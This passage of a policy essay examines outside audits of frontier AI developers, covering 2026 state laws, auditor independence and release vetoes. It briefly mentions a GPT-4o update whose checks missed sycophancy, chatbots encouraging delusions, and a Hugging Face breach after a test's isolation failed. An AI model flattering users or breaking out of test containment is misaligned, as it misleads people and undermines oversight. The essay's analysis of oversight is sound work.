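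*Judging the conclusion* means checking whether the evidence supports the developer's claim about risk. Repeating one jailbreak 300 times provides almost no evidence about other jailbreaks. An auditor could confirm that the developer had followed its rules, reproduce every test result, and still reject the conclusion that the model is safe to release.

The GPT-4o update shows why this third task matters. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI had run every planned check, and reproduced every good score, without noticing that none of the checks measured sycophancy.

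The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, draws a related distinction between outside assessors who examine how a developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions are well supported, and those who apply independent methods. It regards both as complements to a developer's own assessments, which is reasonable because internal teams know the model best and can run far more tests than outsiders. It also wants developers to choose the timing and depth of assessment that are most likely to be informative. But a developer with that choice could invite assessors only when it expects a good result, or too late to affect the launch.

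Even in a good audit report, the auditor may not judge whether the company's release procedure was strict enough. Brundage and colleagues' hypothetical example of an AAL-2 conclusion omits this judgement: the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. METR came closer to making such a judgement in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, since it examined the company's methods and evidence as well as its model's test results.

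### What the 2026 laws and proposals require

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

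This is mainly a compliance check, but it covers important matters. The law requires a developer to have procedures for approving deployments and managing risks from internal use, so an auditor should ask whether those procedures worked. The requirement to publish also makes it harder to hide a bad result. But the developer could comply with a weak framework as easily as a strong one. The published summary would be more trustworthy if the auditor had to confirm it was fair and the redactions were justified, as METR did for one Anthropic document.

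Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An auditor who visited once a year might examine the approval of a model long after its successor had replaced it.

OpenAI endorsed SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Its support is evidence that developers can afford to comply. A $1 million audit at AAL-2 would cost the smallest company covered 0.2% of its annual revenue.

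California regulates the auditors instead of requiring developers to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains the two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws to register from January 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for *independent verification organisations*. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

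Under the California rules, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the developer for the subject of that audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, which would help an investigator after an accident.

One of the California laws also allows an audit to reduce a developer's legal liability. That could encourage developers to volunteer for audits, but Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection from liability in exchange for a shallow audit would make almost everyone worse off. An audit that only checked compliance should therefore not protect a developer whose conclusion about risk was unreasonable.

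The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. Developers agree to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each developer's board oversees the findings and the response.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main task for the outsider | Who hires the outsider | What can follow a bad finding |
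|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Compliance and internal controls | Developer | Public report; fines for violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; registration due from 2029, with some deadlines moved forward | Controls needed to comply with state law | Developer, if it wants an audit | Auditor must recommend remedies |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Whether internal controls work | Developer | Company repairs the problem under board oversight |

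Congress may go further. Tam's *United States* describes bipartisan bills that would require independent audits and tests before deployment and create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls one of them, the FRONTIER Act, a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The example of the 20 test batches supports Germer's point about records, since an auditor who arrives months later cannot count unlogged runs.

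A draft of the Great American AI Act, made public in June, could also weaken the state laws. It would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). If a court applied that wording to SB 315, the Illinois audits might not begin in 2028. The bill does include a role for independent verification organisations. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, praises the bill for this, but the article's writer works at Fathom, which developed the independent verification approach.

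### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the White House accord for not defining who may carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without these rules, two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter entry rules could bring her company business, but her criticism is correct. An assessor who helped design a safety control should not decide whether it works.

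Financial auditing shows how payment can undermine independence even when an industry has detailed standards. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a critical audit could have cost Andersen both fees. US law later restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

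AI auditors would depend even more on their clients because there are so few frontier developers. In other fields, a common warning sign is one client providing more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If all clients paid the same, a firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and only six companies signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors might need other kinds of clients.

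They also discuss payment by insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. They don't choose between these because there is little evidence about which works best, but at AAL-3 they would require payment from someone other than the developer. A levy alone would not be enough if each developer could still pick the most lenient firm. A public body could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from the levy, so that a critical report would not threaten the auditor's next contract.

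A shortage of qualified people makes this harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They propose accreditation and training, including for university researchers, and an oversight body modelled on the one that inspects US financial auditors. This body could repeat some audits to check their quality and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

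### New York City's hiring law

A law can require audits and still change little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, argues that New York City's law on automated hiring tools appears to have been too narrow in scope to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

The law has required bias audits since July 2023. Employers must publish the results, but under city guidance they do not have to act on them, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The audits cover discrimination by race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability, according to the National Academies. An employer could therefore publish the required audit of a tool that unfairly rejects disabled applicants without revealing the problem.

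The weak results may reflect poor enforcement as well as narrow scope. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found significant gaps in the city's enforcement, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A broader law might have done no better if nobody enforced it. The case also concerns a statistical check of simple hiring outcomes, which is much easier than auditing a frontier model.

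The state laws on frontier AI could repeat the first mistake. Brundage and colleagues find that the California and New York laws do not cover social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The Illinois law, modelled on California's, also concentrates on catastrophic risk. An auditor could find a developer fully compliant with these laws without checking whether its chatbot encourages delusions.

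Making every audit cover everything would be expensive and might produce shallow work. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) classified assessments by specificity and independence, and recommended choosing the level of each to suit the purpose. A narrow test can be useful if the report states what the test left out, but customers may still treat a pass on one narrow question as approval of the whole product.

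### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who would work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Newsom's order of 18 September also raised the possibility of placing independent verification organisations at frontier companies.

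An embedded evaluator could see problems that an annual auditor would learn about too late. An outsider with access to OpenAI's security alerts, for example, could have asked why the test that led to the Hugging Face breach continued after the first warnings.

AAL-3 includes watching training and deployment decisions as they happen. Embedding an evaluator with the developer's team is not enough to reach that level, because the evaluator might see only selected meetings or depend on the developer for pay. People who work alongside a team every day can also easily adopt its assumptions.

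The US Federal Aviation Administration set a worrying precedent by letting Boeing employees act on its behalf when certifying aircraft. In internal surveys, 39% of these representatives reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. AI evaluators would come from outside the company, which should help, but someone other than the developer should also pay them, and they should be able to report to a regulator without the company's permission. Rotating them regularly would make it harder for them to become too close to the company's staff.

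### Should an auditor be able to block a release?

The Illinois law, the California laws and the White House accord do not give auditors the power to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to report their findings, and boards, customers, insurers and regulators to act on them. Desai wants assessors to resist pressure, but would still let the developer decide whether a finding requires release restrictions.

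There are good reasons to give auditors only the power to advise. Companies hire *penetration testers* to try to break into their computer systems, and the two often fix problems together over several rounds. Engineers may be less open with a tester who can cancel their launch. An auditor with a veto would also face more pressure and a greater risk of lawsuits, so small audit firms might refuse to examine the most dangerous models, which most need scrutiny.

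However, advice works only if ignoring it has consequences. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.015% of turnover for a company that takes in $20 billion, and the company could lose far more by delaying a popular model for a week. Bad publicity might matter more, but only if the public learns of the finding before the launch.

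Regulators in other industries can block products whose failure could kill people. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aircraft also need official certification. Under these rules, a safety concern can stop a product from being sold even if the company's sales department disagrees.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that the power to block is not enough either. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it had delegated so much of the work that Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. A regulator could make the same mistake with an AI model by relying on the developer's own tests.

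One compromise would be to follow the EU's approach to ordinary products. Manufacturers can declare many products safe themselves, but for high-risk products an accredited outside body must review the design, run tests and verify the declaration. Public authorities can still order recalls. An AI law could similarly let developers release most updates with an advisory audit, but require an outside auditor's confirmation before they release a model near one of the most serious risk thresholds.

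The auditor would have to confirm that the developer followed its rules, that the important test results hold up when repeated, and that those results support the conclusion about risk. If the auditor could not confirm all three, the release would wait while a public authority decided within a fixed period, such as 20 business days. The auditor, a private firm, could therefore pause a release immediately but would not make the final decision. The developer could also challenge a mistaken finding before the authority, which would not depend on the developer for business.

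This arrangement would slow developers down, and the authority would need enough experts to form its own opinion instead of copying the auditor's. If the arrangement applied only to releases, it would not prevent another Hugging Face breach. The law would need to require the same confirmation before a developer ran high-risk tests with safeguards off, and let the authority suspend a test when the evaluator reported that the test's isolation had failed.
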